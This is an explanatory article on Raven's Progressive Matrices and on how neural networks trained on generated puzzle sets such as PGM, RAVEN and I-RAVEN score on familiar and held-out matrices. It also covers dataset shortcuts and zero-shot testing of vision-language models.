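# Can neural networks solve visual analogies such as Raven's Progressive Matrices on the first attempt, without extensive training?

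## What is a Raven's matrix, and what counts as solving one on the first attempt?

Raven's Progressive Matrices (RPM) is a non-verbal intelligence test in which each problem is a pattern of geometric figures with one piece missing. The test-taker works out the rule behind the pattern and picks the missing piece from a small set of options. The psychologist John C. Raven and the geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose introduced the format in 1936. Clinics, schools, armies and research laboratories have used it ever since, and computer scientists have been writing programs to solve it since the 1960s.

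People usually understand the task as soon as they see a matrix. The neural networks that researchers built for it between 2018 and 2022 needed tens of thousands of practice puzzles, and some needed more than a million. Researchers now give the same puzzles to general-purpose AI models with no practice. Whether these models can solve them depends on what a solver has to find in a matrix and on what "no practice" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

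### The test and what it measures

Raven designed his test so that people could understand the problems without words. Yang and Kunda (2023) recount in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that he was studying with Penrose at the time and developed the test for research into how far heredity and environment account for intellectual disability. That research involved large numbers of parents and children, at home, at school and at work. The established intelligence tests took hours, some of the subjects could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions.

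The Standard version appeared in 1938 with 60 problems. Two more versions followed in 1947, an easier Coloured one, often given to children under 11, and an Advanced one for people who found the Standard version too easy. "Progressive" refers to difficulty, which rises within each set of problems and from one set to the next, as Kunda and colleagues (2016) explain in *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test*. The easiest problems are a single image with a piece cut out, or a 2×2 grid, and offer six options. AI researchers have mostly copied the harder ones, which are 3×3 grids with eight options. The eight visible figures in such a grid are called context panels, and the seven wrong options are called distractors. The chance level, meaning the success rate of guessing blindly among eight options, is 12.5%.

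Raven had also studied with Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Spearman thought one component of *g* was "eductive" ability, the ability to make sense of a confusing situation, and Raven built the matrices to measure it. Most writers now use a later term from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, "fluid intelligence", which means the ability to reason about new problems when no remembered answer will help. Cattell contrasted it with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and habits gained from experience.

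Psychologists value Raven's matrices because scores on them correlate strongly with scores on many other mental tests. When tests are mapped by their correlations, Raven's sits near the centre. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, call matrix tasks strong "albeit impure" indicators of general intelligence. A person who solves hard matrices will probably be good at other reasoning tasks too, but these correlations come from people, so they don't guarantee the same of a program.

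### Five kinds of rule

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the standard account of the rules in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*. They analysed the Advanced version and found that five types of rule, alone or combined, cover almost all of its problems.

| Rule type | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature keeps one value across the row but changes from row to row | Lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row, slanted in the bottom row |
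| Quantitative pairwise progression | A size, position or number rises or falls from each figure to the next | One, two, then three black squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | The first figure plus or minus the second gives the third | A cross, a ring, then a cross inside a ring |
| Distribution of three values | Three values of a feature appear once each | A diamond, a triangle and a square |
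| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two figures and is absent from the other | Two figures contain a vertical line and one does not |

The hardest problems on the test follow the "distribution of two values" rule. Fox and Mitchum (2013) remark in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* that the idea is as familiar as sorting socks, but it is hard to notice that it applies.

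A small invented matrix shows how rules combine. Every figure in it is grey.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 1 square | 2 circles | 3 triangles |
| **Middle row** | 2 circles | 3 triangles | 4 squares |
| **Bottom row** | 3 triangles | 4 squares | ? |

The number of shapes follows a progression, increasing by one across each row. The top row has 1, 2, 3 and the middle row has 2, 3, 4, so the bottom row should have 3, 4, 5. Shape follows a distribution of three values, with one panel of squares, one of circles and one of triangles in each row, and the bottom row is missing circles. Colour is grey throughout the grid, which is simpler than Carpenter and colleagues' constant rule, where a value stays the same within each row but changes between rows. The answer is therefore five grey circles.

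The top row alone doesn't settle which rule is right, because its counts also fit "first plus second equals third" (1 + 2 = 3). (RAVEN, a computer-generated set of Raven-style puzzles from 2019, includes this kind of rule and calls it "arithmetic".) The middle row rules out addition, because 2 + 3 is 5 and the right-hand panel has only four squares. A solver who adopted the addition rule after seeing only the top row would add 3 and 4 and look for seven circles. The core of rule induction, or inferring a general rule from particular cases, is checking a guessed rule against further cases and dropping it if it fails.

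Good distractors are wrong answers that someone could reach by solving only part of the problem. In Carpenter and colleagues' sample problem, several wrong options satisfy one rule and break the others. In the grey matrix, someone who worked out the number but not the shape might choose five grey triangles, someone who worked out the shape but not the number might choose four grey circles, and someone who added might choose seven grey circles.

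The instructions never define a correct completion, which matters when the solver is a machine. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that a solver could in principle find some reason for choosing any of the options. For example, the rule "the count goes up by one but never passes four" fits all eight context panels and gives four grey circles. That answer is wrong only because its rule needs an extra clause that the plain progression doesn't need. Barrett and colleagues say that in practice the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification, so a solver needs some sense of which rules are simple.

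Two different rules can also lead to the same answer. Carpenter and colleagues describe an arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock along a row. A solver can read these as three separate values or as a steady turn of 120 degrees. In the grey matrix, "each row repeats the row above, shifted one place to the left" and "one panel of each shape per row" both give circles. One therefore cannot tell from a correct choice which rule the solver found, or whether it found one.

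People solve matrices step by step. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while they worked through 34 problems. The students compared neighbouring figures in pairs, went back over rows they had already scanned, and described one rule at a time, typically several seconds apart. One student of average ability made sixty separate gazes on a fairly easy problem before choosing an answer. The students got 31% of the problems wrong on average, with individual totals from 2 to 20 errors, and the number of rules in a problem accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Carpenter and colleagues also built computer models of the process, and concluded that people differ mainly in how well they find abstract relations and keep track of several goals at once. A first attempt may therefore include a good deal of trial and error, as long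 as it all happens before the solver answers.

### Three meanings of "without training"

A solver might count as untrained if it has never practised on matrix puzzles with the answers supplied. A stricter condition is that it has never seen such a puzzle, which for an AI model means that its training data contain none, not even one on a web page. The strictest condition is that the solver has no prior learning of any kind.

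Human test-takers nearly meet the no-practice condition, but testers normally give them a short warm-up. The students in Carpenter and colleagues' eye-movement study received two simple practice problems and the standard instructions to look for rules across the rows and down the columns.

It is harder to tell whether a particular adult has seen a matrix before. The puzzles have circulated for decades, and in 1998 the publishers released parallel versions because the originals had become too well known. Some adults have still never seen one, but testers seldom know which.

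Nobody takes the test without prior learning. A five-year-old taking the Coloured version has already spent years learning to see objects, count them and notice that some are alike. Later schooling also seems to matter. Raven scores rose steeply over the twentieth century, and Fox and Mitchum argue that the rise reflects acquired know-how. They compared how often people born around 1940 and people born around 1990 solved each problem of the Advanced test. The two groups had similar overall success rates (60% and 63%), but the later-born did relatively better on problems in which figures that play the same role look different. This relative advantage did not depend on the number of rules in a problem. Fox and Mitchum infer that modern life teaches people to look past appearances to more abstract relations. The comparison is imperfect because the samples came from different countries and had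 different proportions of men and women. But they also cite a meta-analysis of nearly a quarter of a million test-takers, in which scores rose with years of education.

People may learn even the category "triangle." Fox and Mitchum suggest that readers treat three-sided figures of different proportions as the same shape because they learned to do so when they learned to read.

A neural network with no prior learning would have random internal settings and score at chance on any matrix. The useful comparison is therefore between solvers that have learned a great deal about other things but little or nothing about matrices. People fit this description, and a general AI model might too, if its training data contained few enough of these puzzles.

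### How a network can learn, before and during the test

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Researchers name different kinds of learning mostly according to whether and when the weights change, and what the network learns from.

In supervised training, a network receives many problems with their correct answers, and a program adjusts the network's weights after each batch to make those answers more probable. Barrett and colleagues trained networks this way on PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), a large set of Raven-style puzzles that they generated with a computer program. For each puzzle, the networks received the eight context panels and the eight options, and were trained to predict the label of the correct option.

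Pretraining is a long first round of training that does not target any particular later task. It uses a very large and varied dataset, usually text or text with images. A language model gains most of its knowledge this way, typically by learning to predict the next piece of a text. A vision-language model is a pretrained model that takes images as well as text and answers in text.

A zero-shot test gives a model a kind of task it has not been trained on, with no solved examples in the prompt (the model's text and image input). Instructions are allowed. A few-shot test adds a few solved examples to the prompt, such as three other matrices with their answers before the grey one. Using such examples, or any other information in the prompt, to do a new task without any change to the model's weights is called in-context learning. A matrix always allows some in-context learning, because its two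 complete rows are examples of the rule.

Test-time training changes the model's weights by briefly training it, before it answers, on the examples that come with the test puzzle. Even a model that had never practised on that kind of puzzle before the test has therefore trained on this one by the time it answers.

"First attempt" can also mean one answer per puzzle, regardless of training, and Raven's test allows only one. If a solver could make two different choices out of eight, blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time instead of 12.5%, and with three choices 37.5%. Learning that the first choice was wrong can also help rule out the hypothesis behind it. For example, a solver who learns that seven grey circles is wrong has reason to drop the addition rule. A score from several tries is therefore not comparable with a score from one. A computer can also generate a hundred answers and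 submit only the most common one. That still counts as one attempt for scoring, just as a person's sixty gazes before answering do, though it may take far more computation.

### Why practice spoils the measurement

Psychologists have long worried that practice raises scores on matrix tests without raising the ability behind them. Barrett and colleagues, citing earlier studies of human test-takers, write that too much preparation can invalidate such tests because people learn test-specific tricks that save them from having to reason. For example, a person coached to expect five kinds of rule can try each one in turn. Barrett and colleagues do not say how much preparation raises scores.

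Test designers plan for this risk. Chierchia, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2019), in *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, published 80 new matrix problems with four options each. They made three versions of every problem, using different shapes, so that people returning for a second session would not see familiar items. They also warn that people may train on the published problems, and suggest that researchers screen for this. These precautions do not measure how much practice helps.

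Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024) object on these grounds to earlier studies that trained networks on one batch of matrices and tested them on another. In *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* they call this an "ill-posed" way to assess reasoning, arguing that matrices reflect reasoning ability only in solvers who have not trained on them. High scores after training could show only familiarity with the format and its handful of rules. They conclude that a fair test has to be zero-shot. The paper also introduces MaRs-VQA, a set of 1,440 test questions for vision-language models that the researchers made from Chierchia and colleagues' problems.

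Barrett and colleagues saw the same danger and thought it more acute for networks than for people, because networks can memorise so much. But they drew a different conclusion, that experimenters can still learn something about reasoning from a trained network if they control what the training leaves out. For example, they could train it on matrices where the number or size of the shapes increases, then test it on matrices where the colour gets darker. This is a held-out test, meaning that it uses rules, features or combinations deliberately kept out of training. Success would be evidence that the network had learned what "increasing" means in general.

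The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A held-out test is useful for checking whether practice produced a general rule or a narrow trick, but it cannot show what a network does with its first matrix. Cao and colleagues have the stronger argument on that question.

Their own comparison does not fully meet that standard, however. The human benchmark for MaRs-VQA is 69%, the average score of 659 people aged 11 to 33 tested by Chierchia and colleagues. Group averages ranged from 61% in the youngest group to 81% among adults. Participants gave one answer per problem, but they first did practice problems until they got three right, and after every problem, practice or real, they were shown whether their answer was correct. The models in Cao and colleagues' study got no solved examples or feedback, but their prompt described the structure of the puzzles, including the kinds of rule and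 the features the rules apply to, which is close to what a coach would tell a human candidate. A zero-shot test guarantees only that the testers gave the model no practice, so the model may still have seen such puzzles in pretraining.

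## How do networks trained on thousands of matrices choose an answer?

The 60 problems of Raven's Standard version are far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs that generate matrices in bulk. Most of the work between 2018 and 2022 used two of the resulting datasets, PGM and RAVEN, and by 2020 the best networks scored above 90% on both. Some of those scores came from learning about the rules, but others came from a flaw in RAVEN's wrong answers that let a network find the right option without seeing the matrix.

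### How a program makes a matrix

In PGM, a dataset that Barrett and colleagues built at DeepMind, every rule is a triple of a relation, an object and an attribute. The relation is progression, AND, OR, XOR or "consistent union", which Carpenter and colleagues called distribution of three values. The object is either shapes or lines drawn behind them, and the attribute is size, type, colour, position or number.

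AND, OR and XOR each combine two panels to make the third. Applied to position, AND puts a shape in the third panel wherever both of the first two have one, OR wherever at least one of them does, and XOR wherever exactly one does. Under XOR, a shape that appears at some position in a row therefore appears there in exactly two of the three panels. This is Carpenter and colleagues' "distribution of two values" rule. Some combinations make no sense; for example, line types cannot progress because they have no natural order. This leaves 29 usable triples.

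The generator makes a puzzle in four steps:

1. It picks one to four triples at random.
2. It picks values that obey them, such as 1, 2, 3 for a progression in number.
3. It fills in the remaining attributes, either with one constant value or with random values that create no accidental rule.
4. It draws the panels as images.

The grey matrix introduced earlier would have two triples, [progression, shape, number] and [consistent union, shape, type]. It is an easy case because all its shapes are the same grey. If it had distracting variation, the shade might change at random from panel to panel and random lines might appear behind the shapes. A solver would then have to work out that neither the shade nor the lines matter.

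RAVEN's rules run only along the rows, but it has more rules per puzzle, an average of 6.3 against 1.4 in PGM, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2022 survey, *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. RAVEN also has seven layouts, such as a single central shape, a 2×2 grid of shapes, or one shape inside another. The dataset is much smaller, with 42,000 training puzzles and 14,000 test puzzles, compared with 1.2 million and 200,000 in PGM.

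### From pixels to a choice

Barrett and colleagues designed the Wild Relation Network for PGM and named it after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. The network scores each of the eight options separately. To score "five grey circles" in the grey matrix, it puts that panel in the empty corner and processes the resulting nine panels.

A small convolutional network, which scans an image with many small pattern detectors, first turns each panel into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network receives only pixels, and no one specifies which numbers should represent the count or the shape, so it must learn during training to encode the useful information.

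Each embedding also includes a tag for the panel's position in the grid. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) removed these tags in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, the network's score on PGM fell from 62% to 39%. They concluded that the network had been taking a shortcut by memorising positions. A simpler explanation is that without the tags, the network cannot identify which three of the nine panels form a row.

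A second small network, *g*, then takes the embeddings two at a time. Nine panels give 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel paired with itself. For every pair, *g* produces another list of numbers, which after training might reflect something like "one more shape than in the other panel". The network adds the 81 lists together, and a third small network, *f*, turns the total into a single score:

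$$s_k = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} g(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of the option, from 1 to 8, and $s_k$ is its score. The embeddings of the eight context panels are $x_1$ to $x_8$, and $x_9$ is the embedding of option $k$. The two sums together run over all 81 pairs of these nine embeddings.

After eight rounds the network has eight scores, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

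$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_8}}$$

If the five grey circles score 2 and every other option scores 0, softmax gives the circles a probability of 51% and each of the others 7%. The network's answer is the option with the highest probability.

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss function, which gives a large number when the network assigns the right option a low probability. For each batch of puzzles, the program uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, stress that the trained network works on new inputs only if they are statistically similar enough to the training data. They cite work on MRI scans in which a different tissue contrast was enough to make networks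 much less accurate.

The Wild Relation Network applies a fixed calculation, tuned by training on other matrices, to each test puzzle, whereas a person facing a new matrix looks for its rule. Whatever the network has learned about progressions is spread across its weights, which do not change between test puzzles. No step in the calculation produces a statement such as "the count goes up by one".

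### Scores on PGM from 2018 to 2020

PGM has several versions that differ in what the training puzzles leave out. In the "neutral split", the training and test puzzles can both contain any rule and any value, but no puzzle appears in both sets. Barrett and colleagues trained their own network and several standard ones on this split.

| Network | How it takes in the puzzle | Score on the neutral split |
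|---|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network | Compares panels in pairs, one option at a time | 62.6% |
| Wild-ResNet | Deep image-recognition network, one option at a time | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Deep image-recognition network, all 16 panels together | 42.0% |
| LSTM | Processes the panels as a sequence | 35.8% |
| CNN-MLP | Small image-recognition network, all 16 panels together | 33.0% |
| ResNet-50, options only | Receives the eight options and no matrix | 22.4% |

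The options-only network scored 22.4%, above the chance level of 12.5%, so the options alone contain a little information about the answer. This makes the other scores look less impressive. The small image-recognition network, for instance, gained only about 11 points from having the matrix.

On puzzles with a single rule, the Wild Relation Network scored 80% when the rule concerned the number of shapes and 26% when it concerned their size. XOR was the hardest relation for the network, and the equivalent relation is also the hardest for people. Distracting variation lowered the network's score, which was 78.3% on puzzles without it.

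Barrett and colleagues then trained the network to name the kinds of relation, object and attribute in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. This raised its score to 76.9%. It chose the right option 87% of the time when it named these correctly and 35% of the time otherwise. This is fairly good evidence that its answers depended on the rules, although hard puzzles could also have caused both kinds of error.

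Barrett and colleagues gave no human score for PGM because people take such tests without training, so comparing them with trained networks would be misleading. In informal trials, people very experienced with matrix tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

Two years later Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, reached 98.0% on the neutral split. They kept the basic design of the Wild Relation Network and made four changes:

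| Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network of 2018 | 62.6% |
| A penalty on large weights, in place of randomly switching off parts of the network during training | 82.3% |
| Three rounds of pairwise comparison instead of one | 84.3% |
| Twenty numbers for the brightness of each pixel instead of one | 96.4% |
| A different method for calculating the weight updates | 98.0% |

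More than half of the improvement came with the penalty on large weights, which gave the network no new way to compare panels. The low 2018 score was therefore partly due to how Barrett and colleagues had trained the network, and was a poor guide to what such a network could learn. The extra rounds of comparison helped mainly with XOR, which makes sense because no single pair of panels can show whether an XOR rule holds. The brightness encoding helped mainly with colour.

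The final network needed about 240 passes through the training set, or nearly 300 million puzzle presentations. The result also varied between training runs. About half of the runs with the brightness encoding settled at a lower level, no better than without it. On the two held-out tests that Jahrens and Martinetz tried, their network did slightly worse than the 2018 network.

### A "human-level" score on RAVEN

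Zhang and colleagues built a network called CoPINet for RAVEN, which some of them had published earlier in 2019. Its main novelty was a "contrast module". For each option, the network computes features of the matrix completed with that option. It then subtracts a summary of what all eight completed matrices have in common, to emphasize how each one differs. Psychology studies showing that people learn concepts better by comparing contrasting cases inspired the module.

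CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN, above the 84.4% that Zhang and colleagues report for people. They called the comparison "inherently unfair" because the people had no training comparable to the network's 42,000 puzzles. In a simplified version of the network, removing the contrast module cut the score from 86% to 21%, and they concluded that explicit contrast was arguably crucial to reasoning in machines as well as in people.

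Another explanation was that RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. The table shows how this would work for the grey matrix, whose answer is five grey circles, if all its shapes were medium-sized.

| Option | Number | Shape | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | triangle | grey | medium |
| B | 4 | circle | grey | medium |
| C | 5 | circle | black | medium |
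| D | 5 | circle | grey | medium |
| E | 7 | circle | grey | medium |
| F | 5 | circle | grey | small |
| G | 5 | square | grey | medium |
| H | 5 | circle | white | medium |

Six of the eight options have five shapes, six contain circles, six are grey and seven are medium-sized. Only option D, the right answer, has the most common value for all four attributes, so someone who had never seen the matrix could find it by counting.

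Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tested whether networks could learn this shortcut. They trained CoPINet on RAVEN's answer options alone, and it scored 94.2%, higher than with the matrix included. A ResNet showed a larger gap, scoring 71.9% on the options alone and 53.4% on the whole puzzle. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, independently found the same flaw with a ResNet that scored 80.2% on the options alone.

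A network can exploit the shortcut only if it compares the options with one another, as CoPINet's contrast module does. Benny and colleagues trained a version of CoPINet that scored each option without access to the others, and its accuracy on RAVEN was only 18.4%. The experiments do not prove that the full CoPINet ignored the matrix, but its 91.4% accuracy is not evidence that it used the matrix.

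### Two repairs

Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's matrices and replaced the options. Their version, I-RAVEN (the "I" is for "impartial"), picks three attributes of the right answer and one alternative value for each, then offers all eight combinations. In the grey matrix, the alternatives might be four instead of five, triangles instead of circles, and black instead of grey. The options would then be:

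| | Grey circles | Grey triangles | Black circles | Black triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five** | right answer | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Four** | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Every value now appears in exactly four options, so counting values doesn't help identify the answer. On I-RAVEN, the accuracy of the options-only versions of ResNet and CoPINet fell to 12.2% and 14.2%, close to chance. CoPINet's accuracy with the whole puzzle also fell, from 91.4% to 46.1%.

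As a side effect, the repair lets a solver ignore every rule that doesn't concern the three attributes in which the options differ. A solver that works out one of these attributes, such as the number of shapes, and guesses the other two will be right 25% of the time. One that works out two will be right half the time. A middling score on I-RAVEN may therefore come from partial solutions.

Benny and colleagues repaired the dataset differently. Their RAVEN-FAIR starts with the right answer and adds distractors one at a time, each time changing one attribute of any option already in the set, right or wrong. As a result, the right answer is no longer reliably at the centre of the group. An options-only ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR, about the same as the 18.6% it scored on PGM. Benny and colleagues consider a result slightly above chance acceptable, because distractors have to resemble the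 right answer to be tempting. Małkiński and Mańdziuk reply that some bias evidently remains, and recommend I-RAVEN. They have the better case, since I-RAVEN's distractors also resemble the right answer but reveal almost nothing about which option is right.

The choice of wrong answers affects a network's accuracy even when the network cannot compare the options. Benny and colleagues trained one kind of ResNet, which rated each option separately, on four versions of RAVEN that differed only in their wrong answers. It scored 40.4% with the original ones, 58.4% on RAVEN-FAIR, 82.9% with wrong answers drawn at random from the same layout as the correct one, and 94.4% with wrong answers drawn from all layouts. A score on a matrix test therefore means little unless one knows how the designers chose the wrong answers.

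Some networks did learn to solve the repaired puzzles. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, chained three small networks together. One picks out the objects in a panel, one extracts their attributes, and one checks whether a relation holds across the matrix. The same relation network has to handle every attribute, which pushes it to learn a form of progression that works for both size and colour. The researchers used their knowledge of how matrices work to design the system, but they did not specify the rules.

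The Scattering Compositional Learner scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN and 88.9% on PGM's neutral split. It scores each completed matrix separately before comparing them, so it could not use the counting shortcut. Wu and colleagues also found a unit in the trained network whose activity fell almost linearly as the objects got bigger. The network had apparently learned to measure size, although the only labels in its training were the right answers.

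| Solver | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, options only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| ResNet, whole puzzle | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| Scattering Compositional Learner, whole puzzle | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| People | 84.4% | not reported |

The network's 95.0% is not directly comparable with the human 84.4%. Wu and colleagues note that the human figure comes from the original RAVEN, so the people and the network were given different sets of wrong answers. They also had different amounts of practice.

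### What the networks had practised

A score of 95% on I-RAVEN or 98% on PGM shows that a network starting from random weights can learn, from pixels and correct answers alone, to detect relations such as progression and XOR in pictures that were not in its training set. Options-only tests rule out the possibility that the network finds the I-RAVEN answers from cues in the options alone, and on PGM those cues are far too weak to explain 98%.

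But the relations were familiar. PGM's 1.2 million training puzzles use 29 triples, with an average of about 1.4 per puzzle, so a typical triple appears in more than 50,000 puzzles. At test time, the network only needs to recognise which of these rules apply. Małkiński and Mańdziuk say the neutral split measures whether a network understands what a matrix puzzle is, rather than whether it can handle a new kind. Barrett and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that their network's solutions matched those of successful human solvers.

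Zhang and colleagues trained CoPINet on smaller and smaller portions of PGM and tested it on the full test set. With little training, the scores were very different.

| Training puzzles from PGM | CoPINet's score |
|---|---|
| 293 | 14.7% |
| 4,688 | 18.4% |
| 18,750 | 22.1% |
| 75,000 | 32.4% |
| 300,000 | 43.9% |
| 1,200,000 | 56.4% |

After nearly 19,000 PGM puzzles, CoPINet did about as well as Barrett and colleagues' options-only network had done after 1.2 million. It improved much faster on RAVEN, reaching 44% after 658 puzzles and 86% after 21,000, but that may largely show how quickly it learned the shortcut. CoPINet was not the best network on PGM, and a better one might have needed fewer examples. But CoPINet scored barely above chance after 293 puzzles, while Carpenter and colleagues gave their students only two practice problems.

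Barrett and colleagues built PGM largely for held-out tests, which would show whether a network had learned more than a list of familiar patterns. But few researchers used it that way; of the 32 methods whose PGM results Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected, only nine had scores on every version of the dataset.

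## Do trained networks apply their rules to matrices unlike those they trained on?

A network that scores 98% on familiar kinds of matrix may have picked up surface statistics (regularities in the training images that tend to go with right answers), as CoPINet could on RAVEN. Or it may have learned real rules, such as progression and XOR, but only for the attributes they applied to in training.

These two readings lead to different predictions. A network that relies on surface statistics would probably fail when familiar rules appear in new combinations. A network whose rules are tied to attributes should handle new combinations, but fail when a familiar relation applies to an attribute it was never paired with in training. PGM includes both kinds of test.

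### PGM's eight regimes

Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of PGM, called regimes, each with its own training set of 1.2 million puzzles. In the table below, sizes run from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest). The examples are only illustrations, because the researchers chose the held-out triples and pairs of triples at random.

| Regime | What training leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the exact test puzzles | Number follows a progression in both training and test puzzles |
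| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | Shapes grow through sizes 2, 4, 6 in training and 3, 5, 7 in the test |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the values of colour and size | Shapes grow through sizes 1, 3, 5 in training and 6, 8, 10 in the test |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | Training has progressions in number and distributions of three shapes, but never both in one puzzle, as in the grey matrix |
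| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | No training puzzle has rules for both the number and the type of shapes, whatever the relations |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | Training has progressions in number and XOR on size, but no progressions in size |
| Held-out line type | Every rule about the type of line | XOR governs the type of shape in training and the type of line in the test |
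| Held-out shape colour | Every rule about the colour of shapes | XOR governs the colour of lines in training and the colour of shapes in the test |

Outside the neutral regime, every test puzzle contains something that training left out. It may contain familiar rules as well.

### The Wild Relation Network's scores

Barrett and colleagues trained their Wild Relation Network, which compares panels in pairs, separately on each regime. They then tested it on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on and on the held-out kind. They repeated the experiment with the version that learns to name the rules. Chance accuracy is 12.5% in every test.

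| Regime | Familiar puzzles | Held-out puzzles | Held-out puzzles, options only | Familiar puzzles, with rule naming | Held-out puzzles, with rule naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 56.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% | 73.4% | 51.7% |
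| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% | 80.0% | 20.1% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 93.6% | 15.5% |
| Held-out line type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 78.1% | 16.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 85.2% | 13.0% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing scores across regimes, because the regimes differ in difficulty. The useful comparison is between familiar and held-out puzzles in the same row.

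New combinations of familiar rules reduced the network's accuracy by about 20 points, but it still did far better than the options-only network. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it had learned to combine relations and attributes rather than just memorising each combination as a separate pattern. But when a whole attribute was new, the network did no better than the options-only network, which had no access to the matrix.

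This second failure may have occurred because the network had learned to ignore the colour of the shapes, which was either constant or random in all 1.2 million of its training puzzles. If so, it could not have applied XOR to colour, even if it had learned XOR well.

Barrett and colleagues think that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They did not test this, and they add that people have limits too. For example, someone who had mastered XOR for colours might be unsure what it means for sizes.

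Extrapolation is different because only the values are new. The network has already trained on the relations, the attributes and their combinations. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive values outside its training range. If so, the problem could lie in the first stage, which turns each panel into numbers, and the later stages might have worked if they had received usable input.

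Learning to name the rules nearly doubled the score on held-out attribute pairs, from 27.2% to 51.7%, but barely helped with new attributes. In the extrapolation regime, it raised the score on familiar puzzles by 24 points, while the score on held-out puzzles fell slightly.

### Better networks, same gap

Later networks did much better in the neutral regime. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) compares ten earlier networks with a new one designed around objects and relations. The table shows three of these networks. It also includes a version of the Scattering Compositional Learner that learned to name rules as well, with scores from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2022 survey. A dash means the comparison gives no score.

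| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Held-out triple pairs | Held-out triples | Held-out shape colour | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahrens and Martinetz's network (2020) | 98.0% | 57.8% | – | – | – | 14.9% |
| Scattering Compositional Learner, with rule naming | 87.1% | 56.0% | 76.6% | 23.0% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| PredRNet (2023) | 97.4% | 70.5% | 67.8% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
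| Slot Abstractor (2024) | 91.5% | 91.6% | 78.3% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 39.3% |

Networks have improved considerably on new combinations, and the Slot Abstractor handled in-between values as well as familiar ones. Its 39.3% on extrapolation was the best in the comparison, though Mondal and colleagues would expect people to score much higher. No network in either collection scored above 17% on held-out shape colour. The Scattering Compositional Learner showed the sharpest contrast, scoring 98.3% on familiar puzzles in that regime and 12.6% on the held-out ones.

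Getting networks to generalise to unfamiliar matrices is still an open problem. In November 2026, *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci) described the gap between fitting familiar puzzles and generalising to new ones as one of the field's central problems.

### A-I-RAVEN

PGM is so large that many researchers used the smaller RAVEN and I-RAVEN, which had no comparable tests of new rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) added such tests in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (the "A" stands for "attributeless").

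In each of the four main regimes of A-I-RAVEN, one attribute stays constant along every row of every training puzzle. In the test puzzles, the same attribute follows a progression, an arithmetic rule or a distribution of three values. For example, a network might train on matrices in which colour never changes along a row, then face one in which the shapes get darker from left to right. It has seen progressions in training, but only in other attributes, such as size. (Position and number count as one attribute here because they are hard to vary separately.)

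Three further regimes hold out two attributes at once. In the last three, colour again follows only one rule in training, this time progression, arithmetic or distribution of three, and the test uses the other rules.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested 13 networks, including the Wild Relation Network, CoPINet, the Scattering Compositional Learner and several later designs. They trained each network in three separate runs on 42,000 puzzles, teaching it to identify the rules as well as choose an answer. The Scattering Compositional Learner had the best average across the ten regimes, 56.3%.

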